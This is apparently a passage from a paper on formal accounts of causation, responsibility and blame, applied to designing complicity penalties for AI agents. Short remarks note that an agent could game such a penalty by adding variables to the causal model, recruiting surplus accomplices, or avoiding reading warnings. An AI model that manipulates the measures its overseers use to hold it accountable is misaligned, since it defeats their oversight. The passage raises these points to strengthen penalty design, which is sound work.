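*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes an awkward case that this repair does not fix. Candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and only A's 17 voters are causes of the victory. If a third candidate, C, is added and gets no votes, B's two voters also become causes of A's victory. In the contingency where eight of A's voters switch to C, A leads C by 9 to 8, and one of B's voters could produce a tie by switching to C. A penalty based on this rule could punish an agent for a result it voted against.

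The modified definition that Halpern proposes removes the problem by restricting the contingencies. It may hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. Part (b) then holds automatically, and the second condition shrinks to one line:

[X ← x′, W ← w\*] ¬φ, where w\* are the actual values of W.

Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, describe such a cause as a but-for cause conditional on some true fact. They consider this version the simplest to state, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts it. It also requires less computation than the original definition. Deciding whether a single act is a cause is NP-complete under this version, so the worst cases are hard, but the same question belongs to a harder class under the original.

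The restriction changes the result for the two assassins. With A₂ held at its actual value of 1, the victim dies whatever the first assassin does, so A₁ = 1 alone is not a cause. Setting both shots to 0 saves the victim, and neither change is enough alone, so the cause is the pair of shots and each shot is *part of a cause*. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes. He also proves that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier versions. A penalty that uses the modified definition has to apply to parts of causes, because otherwise neither assassin is penalized, as under the but-for test.

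Contributions of different sizes separate the rules further. In Halpern's example, company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. The verdicts depend on how much it takes to kill them:

| Amount that kills the fish | But-for | NESS, as Beckers defines it | Original Halpern–Pearl | Modified Halpern–Pearl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | Both | Both | Both | Both, each alone |
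| 80 kg | A only | A only | A; also B if A could have dumped, say, 50 kg | A only |
| 50 kg | Neither | Both | Both | The two together, each as part of a cause |

At 80 kg, whether B is a cause under the original definition depends on how much A could have dumped. If A could only have dumped everything or nothing, B is not a cause. Halpern notes that the law would typically call B a contributing cause here, but he doubts that B's status should depend on A's options. He suggests that a measure of blame, which accounts for B's uncertainty about A, may handle the case better.

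### Suzy, Billy and the choice of model

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's throw was just as accurate and would have shattered the bottle if Suzy's had not. Most people say that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not.

The simplest model has a variable for each throw, ST and BT, and one for the bottle, BS, with BS = max(ST, BT). This equation has the same form as the one for the two assassins, so the verdicts are the same. Neither throw is a cause under the but-for test, each is a cause under NESS and the original definition, and the two together are a cause under the modified definition. No rule that uses only this model could single out Suzy's throw, because nothing in the model distinguishes it from the other.

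Halpern and Pearl add a variable for each rock hitting the bottle, SH and BH:

SH = ST

BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0; otherwise BH = 0

BS = max(SH, BH)

When both children throw, SH is 1 and BH is 0. The but-for test still clears Suzy, since Billy's rock would have hit if she had not thrown. The other rules now separate the two:

- *NESS.* Suzy's throw is sufficient for her rock to hit, and the hit is sufficient for the bottle to shatter. Billy's throw starts no such chain because his rock never hits.
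- *Original definition.* If Billy does not throw, the shattering depends on Suzy. The matching argument for Billy supposes that Suzy does not throw, but part (b) then returns BH to its actual value of 0. The bottle survives despite Billy's throw, so the argument fails.
- *Modified definition.* With BH held at 0, the bottle survives if Suzy does not throw. Billy's throw makes no difference whatever one holds fixed, because Suzy's rock hits anyway.

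Halpern concludes that a model can identify the real cause only if it has a variable whose value depends on which candidate was the cause. He compares this to the evidence in a murder trial, where the side the bullet entered from may show who fired it.

Adding a variable to a model can also make only one of two equal contributors count as a cause. Suppose a model of the two assassins includes a variable that is 1 if only the second bullet strikes and 0 otherwise, and the victim dies if the first assassin shoots or the variable is 1. When both shoot, the variable is 0. If it is held at 0, the death depends on the first assassin, and the second is not even part of a cause. Halpern gives the same argument for a forest fire started by lightning and a match. He regards the result as a feature, because someone who chooses this model is interested in only one of the two sources. An agent with influence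 over the model could exploit this by adding such a variable.

### What counterfactual NESS adds

Plain NESS gives the wrong result when only Billy throws. Suzy's failure to throw means that her rock does not hit. The fact that her rock does not hit, together with Billy's throw, is sufficient for his rock to hit, which shatters the bottle. Under plain NESS, Suzy's *not* throwing is therefore a cause of the shattering.

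Plain NESS can count an agent as a cause even when it refuses to take part, which is a serious fault in a complicity penalty. Suppose a seller needs three fake testimonials, two writers have supplied theirs, and the seller will hire a replacement if agent 1 refuses to write the third. Agent 1's refusal leads to the hiring, and the replacement's testimonial completes the fraud. Plain NESS therefore counts agent 1 as a cause whether it writes or refuses, so the penalty gives it no reason to refuse.

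Beckers's counterfactual NESS test (CNESS) requires X = x to NESS-cause the outcome along some path p. It also requires an alternative value x′ that would not NESS-cause the same outcome along p, or along any path whose variables all belong to p.

Agent 1's refusal leads to the fraud through the replacement. If agent 1 had written the testimonial instead, that testimonial would have contributed directly, along a path whose variables are all on the longer path through the replacement. The refusal therefore fails the new condition. Writing the testimonial meets it, because a refusal would have led to the fraud only through the replacement, who is not on the direct path. Suzy's not throwing fails for the same reason as the refusal, and her throw meets the condition when both children throw.

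The modified Halpern–Pearl definition also gets these cases right, so *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) uses two others to argue for CNESS over it. One changes the prisoner example so that C shoots only because B does not. A has still loaded a gun that nobody fired. If A had not loaded it and B had pulled the trigger, C would not have shot and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have saved him. Under the modified definition, A's loading is therefore part of a cause. It is not a cause under CNESS, because loading the gun could help make up a sufficient set only if B had fired.

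In the other case, which Beckers takes from Rosenberg and Glymour, a gang leader orders his gang to join him in a murder. They all shoot at once, and any one shot would have been enough to kill the victim. The victim would have lived if the leader had neither shot nor given the order, so the leader is a but-for cause. If a single follower had not fired, the victim would still have died. A follower cannot be part of a joint cause with the leader either, because the leader's act suffices alone, which makes the follower superfluous. The modified definition therefore counts only the leader as a cause, while CNESS counts everyone who fired. Rosenberg and Glymour call the modified definition's result "morally intolerable".

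Judgments about examples are not very firm evidence. Beckers shows that the philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther changed their minds about standard cases while proposing seven definitions of causation, yet cited those cases as support. He also proves that their latest definition, which they present as an alternative to counterfactual accounts, has an equivalent counterfactual formulation, so the labels attached to rival theories may matter less than they seem to. Still, the gang case is hard for a designer to dismiss under any theory of causation, because an agent that helps with a crime on orders is a central case of complicity.

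### Testimonials, late arrivals and go-betweens

In the marketplace example, the seller is a but-for cause whenever the fraud succeeds, and therefore a cause under every rule. Three testimonials are enough, and the verdicts on those who write are:

| Rule | Three write | Four write | Five write |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Each is a cause | None is | None is |
| NESS and CNESS | Each is a cause | Each is | Each is |
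| Original Halpern–Pearl | Each is a cause | Each is | Each is |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | Each is a cause alone | Each of the 6 pairs is a cause | Each of the 10 groups of three is a cause |

With five writers, the fraud fails only if at least three of them withdraw, so the modified definition identifies groups of three as causes. The size of these groups shows how far each writer was from being pivotal, which a graded score can use. If parts of causes count as causes, every rule except the but-for test includes all five writers.

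The result is the same if four of the five write only because the fifth tells them to. Any three of the four could still stop the fraud by refusing together, so the modified definition counts each of the four as part of a cause. If a single testimonial were enough, the four would not count, just as the gang's followers do not.

Timing affects who counts as a cause. Suppose that the marketplace reads only the first three testimonials to arrive, and that the model records which ones were read. The last two writers are then in Billy's position and are not causes under any of the rules, although they did exactly what the others did. Beckers says that an assassin whose bullet arrives too late is not responsible for the death, though his act is still blameworthy. A penalty can preserve that distinction and still deter the late writer if it averages over the orders of arrival the writer thought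 possible.

An agent can be a cause even when their contribution depends on another person's free choice. Suppose agent 6 writes nothing but gives writer 1 a false purchase record, without which writer 1 could not write. Writer 1 is free to decline, so the model includes that decision as a variable, and the equation sets X₁ to 1 if agent 6 supplies the record and writer 1 decides to use it. When three agents write, including writer 1, the fraud would fail without the record, so agent 6 is a but-for cause. When five write, including writer 1, agent 6 is a NESS and CNESS cause through writer 1's testimonial, a cause under the original definition, and part of a cause under the modified one. If writer 1 declines, the record contributes nothing, and agent 6 is not a cause even if the fraud succeeds with other writers.

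Halpern describes an extension that could break the chain. It starts from a case in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, which nobody has poisoned. The man survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, which is the same equation as for the two assassins. Yet most people deny that the antidote caused his survival, so the equations alone cannot determine what counts as a cause. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock therefore rank situations by how normal they are, and admit a contingency only if the resulting situation is at least as normal as what actually happened. A situation with poison in the coffee may be less normal and so be excluded.

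According to Halpern, a normality ranking can also capture the legal rule that a later deliberate act breaks the chain of causation. If Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob drops a cigarette in it, Anne is a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he acted maliciously. Such a ranking could likewise exclude agent 6 as a cause because writer 1 chose to lie. Halpern also acknowledges that a modeller could defeat any causal claim by choosing a suitable ranking. A designer who needs normality to deal with antidotes should therefore not let it exclude a helper merely because someone else then did wrong.

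## Degree of responsibility and harms with more causes than they needed

Several rules for actual causation give each writer of fake testimonials the same verdict whether there are three writers or five, although with five no single refusal would have stopped the fraud. Chockler and Halpern replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. They count how many other things would have had to be different for an act to be pivotal, and the score falls as that count rises.

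### Counting the changes

An act X = x that is not a cause of an outcome φ, under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, has a degree of responsibility of 0. If it is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

dr = 1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must take new values before φ depends on X. The new values have to form a contingency that the definition permits, so Billy scores 0 in a model that shows Suzy's rock arriving first. An act that is already pivotal needs no changes and scores 1.

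Suppose a committee of eleven elects Mr B by 11 votes to 0. Each voter is pivotal only if the other ten split evenly, which takes five switches, so k = 5 and each voter scores 1/6. If Mr B wins 6–5, each of his six voters scores 1 because the other ten votes already split evenly. The five who voted for his opponent score 0. In a vote of 1,001 to 0, each voter scores 1/501.

The number k counts only variables set to new values, not those held at their actual values, so Suzy's score depends on the model. In the simple model, which does not record whose rock hits, her throw is pivotal only if Billy does not throw. That is one change, so she scores 1/2. In the detailed model, we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. Suzy's throw is then pivotal without any changes, so she scores 1.

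Chockler and Halpern find this contingency somewhat unreasonable, because in it Billy throws accurately, nothing gets in the way, and his rock still misses. They mention a refinement in which the modeller lists the allowable settings. If the list excludes this one, the contingency must be one in which Billy doesn't throw, and Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 again.

The same is true of the testimonials. If five agents write testimonials and the model records only who wrote, each agent scores 1/3. If the model also records that the marketplace read only the first three, those three writers score 1 each and the other two score 0.

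Lagnado and Gerstenberg point out in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility* that the score also depends on what counts as one change. If committee members could abstain but not switch sides, voter 1's score after an 11–0 win would be 1/11 instead of 1/6, because all ten others would have to abstain before voter 1 became pivotal. Or suppose one firm runs writers 2 to 5, and the model has a single variable for how many testimonials the firm supplies. Changing that variable from four to two makes agent 1 pivotal, so agent 1 scores 1/2. If the firm can supply only all four or none, no setting makes agent 1 pivotal, and agent 1 scores 0 for the same act.

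Moving to a later Halpern–Pearl definition changes less. Halpern obtains the same voting scores from the 2005 version. In the modified version, contingencies only hold variables at their actual values, so k would always be 0 and the score has to count something else. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which studies teams of agents that act on partial information, bases the adapted score on the size of the joint cause that an act belongs to and the size of the contingency. After an 11–0 vote, six voters form a joint cause because they could have changed the result by switching together, and each again scores 1/6. But if the size of the contingency includes variables held at their actual values, Suzy scores 1/2 even in the detailed model.

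### The score for fake testimonials

The fraud needs three testimonials. With m writers, m − 3 of the others have to withdraw before any one writer is pivotal, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/(m − 2). The last column of the table gives agent 1's objective if it writes, using the earlier payment of 1 and penalty weight of 5.

| Writers | Changes needed (k) | Each writer's score | Sum of writers' scores | Agent 1's objective |
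|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 | −0.67 |

Refusing is worth 0, so agent 1 refuses in all three cases. Every helper's score is positive, so surplus help doesn't reduce the penalty to zero, as it can under the but-for test. But the penalty shrinks as more agents join. If the marketplace had room for eight writers, each would score 1/6, and the payment would exceed the penalty of about 0.83. To keep deterring them, the designer would have to raise λ in proportion to one plus the number of changes needed to make each writer pivotal. An agent can also lower its own score by recruiting surplus writers.

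The score does not divide up a fixed total. Three writers are each fully responsible, so their scores sum to 3, and the sum approaches 1 only as the surplus grows very large. If a single testimonial were enough, m writers would score 1/m each and the sum would always be 1, but the resemblance to an equal division is a coincidence of that case. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, compare the score to the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's view that several people can be fully responsible for one outcome, where "fully" means "without diminution", not "solely".

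The score measures how close an act came to being pivotal. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to check a system's fault tolerance. If every component scores 1/3 for the system's working, the system can survive the failure of any two. By the same reasoning, a fraud in which every writer scores 1/3 can survive the loss of any two writers, so a penalty based on this score is mildest where the harm is hardest to stop.

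Closeness to being pivotal also leaves out some differences that seem to matter. A voter who decides a 1–0 election and a voter in the majority of a 100–99 election both score 1, though the second might protest that 99 other people voted the same way. Size does not count either. In Chockler and Halpern's example, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can bear 999 pounds, and it collapses. They propose to weight the variables, so that the score becomes

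weight of X / (weight of X + weight of the variables in the contingency)

using the lightest contingency that works. This does not help with their own example. The porch would have held without either load, so both people are pivotal, the contingency is empty, and each scores 1 with or without weights. (Chockler and Halpern put the unweighted score at 1/2, which does not follow from their definition.) The weights do make a difference if either load is enough. For a porch that can bear only 50 pounds, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1.

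### Whether surplus causes lessen responsibility

The argument so far assumes that a contributor to an 11–0 result is less responsible than a contributor to a 6–5 result. American tort law often conflicts with this assumption. Suppose that Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, which suggests that each should pay $50. But Chockler and Halpern cite a standard principle that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury, and if Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. Courts have to decide who bears the loss, and they may make Suzy pay because otherwise the owner would bear it. The tort rule is therefore weak evidence about blame, but it shows that the assumption needs an argument.

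Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, isolates the premise with two cases. In *Victim*, two assassins who do not know of each other shoot the same person, and one bullet is enough to kill. *Hardy Victim* is the same, except that the victim is unusually tough and it takes both bullets to kill. Each assassin's degree of responsibility is 1/2 in *Victim* and 1 in *Hardy Victim*, although all four did the same thing with the same intention. Bernstein asks whether one pair is more morally responsible than the other and, if so, which.

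One could answer that the assassins do not differ in responsibility, since nobody controls how tough a stranger is. Bernstein rejects this because it separates responsibility from what an agent contributed, and prefers the principle that responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to the agent's causal contribution to it. That principle makes responsibility partly a matter of luck, and it does not settle which assassins contributed more.

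If causing means producing an effect, for example by transferring energy, each bullet in *Victim* did everything needed to kill the victim and each bullet in *Hardy Victim* did half. The assassins in *Victim* are then more responsible. The ranking reverses if causing means that the effect depends on the cause, because either assassin in *Hardy Victim* could have saved the victim by not firing. Bernstein supports the second reading with a case in which five soldiers must all press their buttons to launch a weapon at a group of children. Four press and one refuses, and the refuser seems to be the hero who saved them. In another case, a hundred assassins each press a button that would be enough to kill the victim, and many people feel that the number of assassins lessens each one's responsibility.

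Bernstein takes neither side and doubts that the leading theories of causation can settle the matter. If contribution is measured by energy transferred, a soldier who dances on her button contributes more to a launch than one who simply presses it, but that difference has no moral significance. Simple dependence provides no way to rank the two.

A designer has a reason independent of these intuitions to prefer the second reading. A penalty is meant to change what an agent does, and persuading one assassin to hold fire saves the victim only in *Hardy Victim*. This supports a higher penalty in *Hardy Victim*, but not a low one in *Victim*, where persuading both assassins would save a life. The luck Bernstein identifies is also less troubling if the penalty averages over what the agent thinks possible, because an assassin who does not know how tough the victim is faces the same expected score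 in both cases.

### Causing together and contributing in shares

The first reading can be stated more exactly. Kaiserman (2016), in *Causal Contribution*, denies that one event can be more of a cause than another, but holds that causes can contribute to different extents. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, compare causes to people surrounding a tree. Alice and Bob surround it together, though neither does so alone. It makes no sense to say Alice surrounded the tree more than Bob did, but she may have contributed more to surrounding it.

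On this view, the two shots in *Hardy Victim* caused the death together. They are alike, so Kaiserman's formula for joint causes gives each a share of 1/2. In *Victim*, each shot was sufficient, so each is a complete cause by itself and has a share of 1. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the reverse, with 1 for each shot in *Hardy Victim* and 1/2 for each in *Victim*.

The two approaches also differ on the testimonials. If one treats the seller's submission as a background condition, any three testimonials form a complete cause, and each writer's share in it is 1/3. The share is still 1/3 when four or five agents write, because extra writers add more groups of three but don't make any group larger. One could instead average each writer's share over all the groups, counting it as 0 in groups that exclude the writer. Each writer would then get 1/4 with four writers and 1/5 with five, and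 the shares would always add up to 1.

Shares within a group are attractive as a basis for a penalty because surplus helpers do not dilute them, but they shrink as a wrong requires more helpers. Each of fifty people whose help is indispensable would have a share of 1/50, although any one of them could have prevented the harm by refusing. In *Causal Contribution in War*, Beebee and Kaiserman (2020) acknowledge the related difficulty that an agent's contribution depends on features of the situation outside the agent's own action, so contributions may be hard to discern and may not match intuitions about who is liable to defensive harm.

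Baron and colleagues, including Beebee, now argue that talk of degrees of causation or contribution adds nothing. Some theories measure how necessary or how nearly sufficient an event was, while others use distance in time or energy transferred. Whichever quantity a theorist picks, they can use it to assign responsibility directly, without first turning it into a degree of causation. Often it is enough to ask how much harm each person caused. Someone whose waste put ten litres of poison into a lake is more culpable than someone whose waste put in a drop, and calling the first person more of a cause adds nothing. A death doesn't come in amounts, but responsibility for it can still depend on who planned more or whose act made it more likely.

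They also argue that there is no overall degree of responsibility. Their example is their own paper. One author might have had the idea without which there would have been no paper, another put in most of the hours, and a third written most of the words. Ranking the authors overall would mean combining their rankings on each contribution, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings satisfies a short list of plausible conditions. These include that no single ranking always decides the result, and that the order of two items depends only on how they compare with each other.

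Kaiserman's best reply is pluralism. Baron and colleagues quote a 2018 article in which he grants that "more of a cause" can refer to several measures, none better than the others except for particular uses. They object that it is then unclear why all of them should count as measures of *causation*. That dispute matters little to a designer, who has a specific use in mind and can penalise an agent for being close to pivotal without claiming that closeness is the true degree of causation. Arrow's theorem is also less of an obstacle for a designer than for a philosophical theory, because it concerns rankings, and a designer can put several quantities on a common numerical scale and add them up. The designer then has to choose the weights and defend them.

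### Reasons not to join in a harm that will happen anyway

*Victim* has a harder version, in which each assassin knows about the other. In *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, Barry and Øverland ask whether an agent has any reason to refrain when it knows that the harm will occur anyway. Robinson lives on a small island in a lake. Fifty-one people, including Tom, shovel garden waste into the lake, the water rises, and Robinson drowns. If all 51 loads are necessary, Tom has a strong reason to stop. If Robinson has already drowned when Tom arrives, Tom has no such reason. In the disputed case between these two, 40 loads are enough to drown Robinson and Tom knows that 50 other people are shovelling.

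A sceptic says that Tom may go ahead, because he gains something and makes nobody worse off. Many people feel otherwise, but the sceptic can explain the feeling away by noting that we associate dumping waste with its usual effects and can rarely be sure in real life that our own contribution is surplus. A familiar reply from the philosopher Shelly Kagan is that each contributor runs some risk of triggering the harm. That gives people a reason to refrain when they are unsure whether their contribution is surplus, but Tom is sure that his is.

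Barry and Øverland do not claim to refute the sceptic. Their best objection is that if someone could still rescue Robinson by imposing a burden on others, it would be permissible to impose a much greater burden on the 51 than on an innocent bystander. This is hard to explain if none of the 51 had a duty to refrain. The sceptic has to deny the intuition or find another basis for treating the 51 differently from the bystander.

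In their positive account, a close look at how Robinson drowned would often show that the first 40 loads raised the water over the island and the other 11 arrived too late. Tom's reason against shovelling depends on how bad the harm is and on the probability that his load will be among those that cause it. If he is equally likely to be anywhere in the order, that probability is 40/51, or about 0.78. If the loads all arrive at once, each person contributes, but only about 78% of each load helps cause the drowning.

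This account relies on describing the harm in fine detail. *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* gives the standard objection that if exactly how a window breaks matters, a dog barking in the distance becomes a cause, because the sound makes the glass vibrate. Barry and Øverland can partly answer this because they require an unbroken process from the act to the harm, so someone whose phone call merely delays an arsonist does not burn down the house. But the sound of the bark does reach the glass, so they would need another reason to exclude it. The problem is smaller for the marketplace, whose records could show which testimonials it read.

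Tom's degree of responsibility is 1/12, because 11 others would have to stop before his load became pivotal. In general, if a harm needs t of m contributions, Chockler and Halpern's score is 1/(m − t + 1), while the probability of being in the set that brings it about is t/m. The two are equal when one contribution is enough and when all are necessary. In every other case the probability is higher, sometimes by a large factor.

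| Measure | Three writers | Four writers | Five writers | *Victim* | *Hardy Victim* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Kaiserman's share of one complete cause | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Probability of being in the set that does the harm | 1 | 3/4 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 1 |

A penalty based on the probability would deter writers in larger groups. With the same payment and the same λ, writing would become worthwhile only with 16 writers, compared with eight under the degree of responsibility. The penalty would still fall towards zero as the number of writers grew.

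Barry and Øverland think that the reason against surplus contributions is weaker than the probability alone implies. Firing a 51-chamber gun with one live round at someone seems worse than being one of 51 people who each add a load when one load is enough. Tom has a 1/51 chance of killing in either case, but only the gun might kill somebody who would otherwise have lived. They conclude that Tom may add his waste if that is the only way to save another person from drowning, but not just to help a neighbour tidy her garden. If his load were necessary to drown Robinson, he could not add it even to save the other person. If he adds surplus waste to extract precious stones from his land, he may not keep all the proceeds.

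This position seems more plausible than either extreme. It treats surplus help as a real but lesser wrong, which broadly supports a score that falls as the surplus grows, but not the particular rate at which 1/(k + 1) falls. One surplus writer halves the degree of responsibility, but nothing in the case of Robinson suggests that one surplus load of waste would halve Tom's reason to stop.

### How far people's judgements follow the score

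Psychologists have tested Chockler and Halpern's score on games in which several players determine whether a team wins. In an early study, which Lagnado and colleagues review, Gerstenberg and Lagnado asked people to play with three hypothetical team-mates. Each player estimated the number of triangles in a complicated figure, and participants then rated every player's responsibility for the result from 0 to 10. The score predicted the ratings better than a simple but-for test did. But participants also blamed players more for larger errors, even when the size of the error did not affect the team's result.

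Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested whether the decline in blame just reflects a fixed amount of blame spread over more people. In their game, a team won if players C and D both succeeded along with at least one of A and B. When three of the four failed, participants blamed A more if the one success was C's than if it was B's. Sharing out a fixed total could not explain the difference, because three players failed in both cases. The score can explain it, because C's success moved A closer to being pivotal, while B's success moved A further away because B was A's substitute.

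When all four failed, however, participants blamed C more than A, although each was two changes away from being pivotal. A becomes pivotal in two changes only if C and D succeed, while C becomes pivotal if D succeeds along with either A or B. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* identifies this as a general limitation of the score, which uses the smallest contingency and ignores how many others there are.

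Lagnado and colleagues propose that people also consider *criticality*, or how important a player seems for success before anyone acts. A real election described by Lagnado and Gerstenberg illustrates the difference. A candidate for a Kentucky city council tied with his opponent at 669 votes each. His wife had not voted, because he had told her that one vote would not matter. Her abstention was pivotal and scores 1, but neither of them could have expected it to be, and he did not blame her.

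For their 2013 experiment, Lagnado and colleagues recruited 40 people online to judge contestants in a game show. Each player had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times before time ran out, and the rules specified which players had to succeed for the team to win. Participants first rated how critical player A was in various teams. They then saw nine sets of four results and rated how responsible A was for each, on a slider that the researchers scored from 0 to 100. Some sets kept A's criticality constant and varied the distance from being pivotal, and one set did the reverse for two pairs of results:

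| What varied | A's degree of responsibility | A's criticality | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from being pivotal | 1/3 | Same throughout | 48 |
| | 1/2 | Same throughout | 58 |
| | 1 | Same throughout | 82 |
| | 1 | Same throughout | 90 |
| Criticality, two changes away | 1/3 | Lower | 31 |
| | 1/3 | Higher | 54 |
| Criticality, one change away | 1/2 | Lower | 25 |
| | 1/2 | Higher | 66 |

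Both factors mattered. Across all the results, the degree of responsibility had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings, compared with 0.74 for the but-for test. The correlation was 0.67 for a simple rule that gives full criticality to a player whose success is necessary and divides it among players who can substitute for each other. A weighted combination of this rule and the degree of responsibility had a correlation of 0.90.

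The experiment is weaker evidence for the exact formula than these figures suggest. In the cases used, the predictions of the graded score and the but-for test correlated with each other at 0.97, and the but-for test did almost as well when combined with criticality, at 0.89. The better evidence for a graded score is that participants gave a player two changes away from being pivotal a rating of 48, while the but-for test gives 0. The ratings also fell more slowly than 1/(k + 1), although 48 on a slider may not mean 48% of full responsibility.

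Baron and colleagues raise another worry about such scales. In studies of causal judgement, people who choose the middle of the scale tend to be less confident, so a middling rating may reflect doubt about whether something was a cause at all. This seems less likely here, because participants knew the rules and the results and rated responsibility instead of causation. A greater limitation is that nobody in these games did anything wrong. The players all had similar intentions, and failing to click a dot fast enough differs from deciding to help with a fraud.

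Lagnado and colleagues also define criticality in terms of probability, as the proportion by which a player's failure lowers the team's chance of winning. In the testimonials case, if each of the other four agents writes with probability 1/2, agent 1's refusal lowers the fraud's chance of success from 11/16 to 5/16. This is a proportional fall of 6/11, which equals Lepora and Goodin's centrality. Both measures can be calculated before agent 1 acts, but the degree of responsibility in an actual case cannot, because it depends on how many others wrote.

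## Blame, beliefs and the cost of refusing

Agent 1 must decide whether to write a fake testimonial before it knows how many others will write one, so it can't compute its degree of responsibility in advance. It can average that degree over the cases it considers possible, which Chockler and Halpern call the degree of blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner later proposed the degree of blameworthiness, which depends on how much an act raises the chance of the harm and how burdensome it would have been to do something else. Both scores use only what holds before the act, but they differ when other people are likely to help cause the harm.

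### Expected responsibility

An agent's epistemic state is the set of situations it considers possible before acting, with a probability for each. A situation combines a causal model with a context, so the agent can be unsure both about the facts and about how the world works. To find the degree of blame, suppose that the agent acts in each situation, work out its degree of responsibility there, and weight the result by the probability of the situation:

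degree of blame = sum over situations s of P(s) × (degree of responsibility in s, once the agent has acted)

Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a firing squad. Ten excellent marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that one rifle holds a live round and the rest hold blanks, but not which rifle is live. The marksman with the live round has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. If a marksman thinks each rifle equally likely to hold the live round, his degree of blame is 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10, even if he fired the live round.

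The degree of blame depends on the marksman's beliefs, even when they are wrong. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has the live round has a degree of blame of 1 and a degree of responsibility of 0. These values are reversed for a marksman who has the live round but is certain that he has a blank. Similarly, a child who pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father can have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of 0.

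Suzy's case has more kinds of uncertainty. She is about to throw a rock at a bottle and considers four situations equally likely:

| Situation | Suzy's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|
| Billy's rock has already shattered the bottle | 0 |
| Billy throws extra hard, and both rocks hit at once | 1/2 |
| Both throw, and Suzy's rock hits first | 1 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 |

Her degree of blame is (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5/8. If the modeller excludes the contingency in which Billy's accurate throw misses, the value for the third situation falls from 1 to 1/2, and her degree of blame falls to 1/2. Disputes about how to model the individual situations therefore also affect the degree of blame.

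### Whose beliefs, and when

The formula works with any epistemic state, and the choice can matter more than the formula does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who honestly believes that a medicine will not harm his patient. The patient has a heart condition, takes the medicine and dies. The literature sent to the doctor warned about patients with this condition, but he was too lazy to read it. His degree of blame depends on which beliefs we use:

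- *What he believed.* He gave no probability to the medicine killing the patient, so his blame is 0.
- *What he should have believed.* If he had read the warning, he would have thought the death likely, so his blame is high.
- *What he believes afterwards.* The death is evidence that the medicine was dangerous. His blame is higher than on his original beliefs, though he may still think that the patient died of something else.

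Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have treated each of these states as relevant to responsibility. Halpern suggests that an agent's actual beliefs matter for intent, and that what the agent should have believed may matter more for liability. He also thinks that beliefs from before the act suit someone deciding whether to act, while later beliefs suit someone judging what happened.

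An agent's degree of blame can differ widely before and after the event. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer, Joe, who sprays his corn with insecticide and so raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Before anyone falls ill, there is a 10% chance that the spraying will cause a cold, so Joe's degree of blame is 0.1. Once Glenn has a cold, the chance that the spraying caused it is 10/30, and Joe's blame rises to 1/3. If a cold costs $300, these figures correspond to penalties of $30 before the event and $100 after it. The expected penalty is the same, because a 30% chance of paying $100 is worth $30. A designer could therefore charge an agent after the event without changing the penalty the agent expects when choosing, provided that the later probabilities come from updating the agent's own earlier ones.

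Specifying what the agent should have believed is harder. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo, 2025) starts from the philosopher Rik Peels's account of which kinds of ignorance excuse. In one of his cases, a father gives his daughter chocolate that a maniac has poisoned. If he had no reason to suspect this, he is blameless. If he had heard that someone was poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood and noticed that the bar was open, he is partly to blame, though less than if he had known. The degree of blame puts these cases in the same order, since it is 0 if he gives poisoning no probability, somewhat higher if he suspects it, and 1 if he knows.

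On Peels's account, ignorance can fully excuse someone who believed the danger did not exist or never considered it. The doctor believed the medicine was safe, but he seems to have no such excuse because he could easily have read the warning. The degree of blame therefore has to depend on an outside standard for what an agent ought to find out. The designer of an AI agent might compute the penalty from what a careful reader would conclude from the same messages, because an agent judged only by its own beliefs can lower its penalty by not reading them.

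Blame can also depend on an observer's beliefs. In *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017) consider a roadworks plan that fails. One contractor is supposed to do preparatory work and later surface the road, but does neither. A second contractor is supposed to lay cables in between, but never gets the chance. If the second contractor was willing, its responsibility for the failure is 0. If it was unwilling, the cause of the failure consists of three refusals, including its own, and its responsibility is 1/3. An observer who thinks it was unwilling with probability q therefore gives it a degree of blame of q/3. Alechina and colleagues suggest presuming that agents were willing unless there is evidence otherwise, which makes the second contractor's blame 0.

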